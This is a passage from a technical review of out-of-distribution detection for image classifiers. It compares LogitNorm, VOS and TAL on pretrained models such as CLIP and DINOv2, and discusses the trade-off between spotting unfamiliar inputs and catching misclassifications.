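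These comparisons use results from two studies, so small differences may come from the training setup. Because Genç and colleagues also paired different losses with different scores, their table compares whole detectors rather than losses alone.

### Large pretrained models and other kinds of data

Many newer detectors start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which can classify images without further training by comparing each picture with the names of the candidate classes. LogitNorm and VOS both change the training loss, so they apply only if a developer fine-tunes the model or trains a new last layer.

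Zhang and colleagues tested two such models on ImageNet. CLIP without further training was much better than an ordinary classifier on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabelled images, did better than the ordinary classifier on both groups once it had a new last layer. All three used the same transformer architecture, so the improvement came from pretraining. In a separate comparison of ordinary classifiers, two transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in OOD detection.

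LogitNorm's mechanism fits CLIP poorly. CLIP scales every image's feature vector to length 1, both in training and in use. If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image's vector and that of class $k$, and $s$ is a constant, the logits and their length are

$$f_k = s\cos\theta_k, \qquad \|f\| = s\sqrt{\sum_{k}\cos^2\theta_k}$$

A fine-tuned CLIP's logits don't depend on the length of the original feature vector, which accounts for much of the gap LogitNorm creates between familiar and unfamiliar images in ordinary networks. The model could still produce shorter logits for unfamiliar images if those images matched all the class names weakly.

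With DINOv2, LogitNorm could train the new last layer but would leave the pretrained features unchanged. The self-supervised networks that Draganov and colleagues studied gave shorter outputs for unfamiliar images, so output lengths might differ usefully even before LogitNorm is applied.

VOS is easier to combine with frozen features. The Gaussians would need fitting only once, because frozen features don't change during training. However, VOS could then no longer reshape the features.

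VOS worked well in Tao and colleagues' tests on a fine-tuned CLIP, though not as well as NPOS. VOS did much worse in Karzanov and Detyniecki's tests on images of retinas and industrial parts.

The main LogitNorm experiments used convolutional networks and everyday photographs. The results are weak evidence of how LogitNorm affects text classifiers, medical image classifiers or fine-tuned transformers, because the features and the kinds of unfamiliar input differ.

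### Wrong answers about known classes

A user might also want to use low confidence to detect a classifier's mistakes on images of classes it knows. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many OOD detection methods, including LogitNorm, make this harder. They attribute this to the methods lowering the confidence of correctly classified images, which then overlaps more with the confidence of misclassified ones.

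The two tasks make conflicting demands on the same score. Suppose a classifier labels one car correctly, mistakes another for a truck and is then given a moose. A detector scores well on an OOD test if it ranks both cars above the moose. A system meant to avoid wrong answers should rank the correctly labelled car first and reject the other two inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues measured this conflict for three post-hoc scores. GRAM compares an input's feature correlations in several layers with those of the training images. The table gives AUROC for each pair of groups.

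| Score | Correct against misclassified | Correct against OOD | Misclassified against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

GRAM separated known from unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier had labelled the known ones correctly, but it could not detect misclassifications. Softmax confidence detected misclassified known images well but often confused them with unfamiliar images. A training method can therefore improve its OOD benchmark results by raising the scores of misclassified known images, which would make errors harder to catch.

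LogitNorm's effect may also depend on how the confidence score uses length. Scott and colleagues found that feature length identified errors better in networks trained with a cosine loss than in ordinary ones. But softmax confidence already detects errors well in ordinary networks, so a more informative length doesn't guarantee an overall improvement.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) builds on LogitNorm but changes how it handles logit length. The paper's example is a picture of a horse's head on a human body, labelled as a horse. LogitNorm gives every training image the same logit length in the loss, so the network can fit this label only by turning the logit vector towards "horse", which teaches it to be confident about an ambiguous picture.

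The newer method, TAL, compares the mean and variance of each image's features with those of recent correctly classified images. It then sets the length of the logit vector in the loss according to how typical the image is. With a longer vector, an ambiguous image can reach a low loss without its logits pointing as closely towards its label. At test time, TAL uses only the direction of the logits as its confidence score, whereas LogitNorm's detector needs their length.

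On CIFAR-100, TAL beat the previous best method by more than 5% on a measure that averages the error rate among accepted predictions as the system accepts more of them. The TAL paper also found that methods designed for OOD detection were poorly suited to detecting errors.

The closest evidence for VOS comes from outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers. *OpenMix* (2023) found that this did not improve the detection of misclassifications. VOS's virtual outliers lie much closer to the known classes, so they might affect borderline images differently. But the VOS loss gives every real training image the same target, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, so it doesn't directly train the network to tell right answers from wrong ones.
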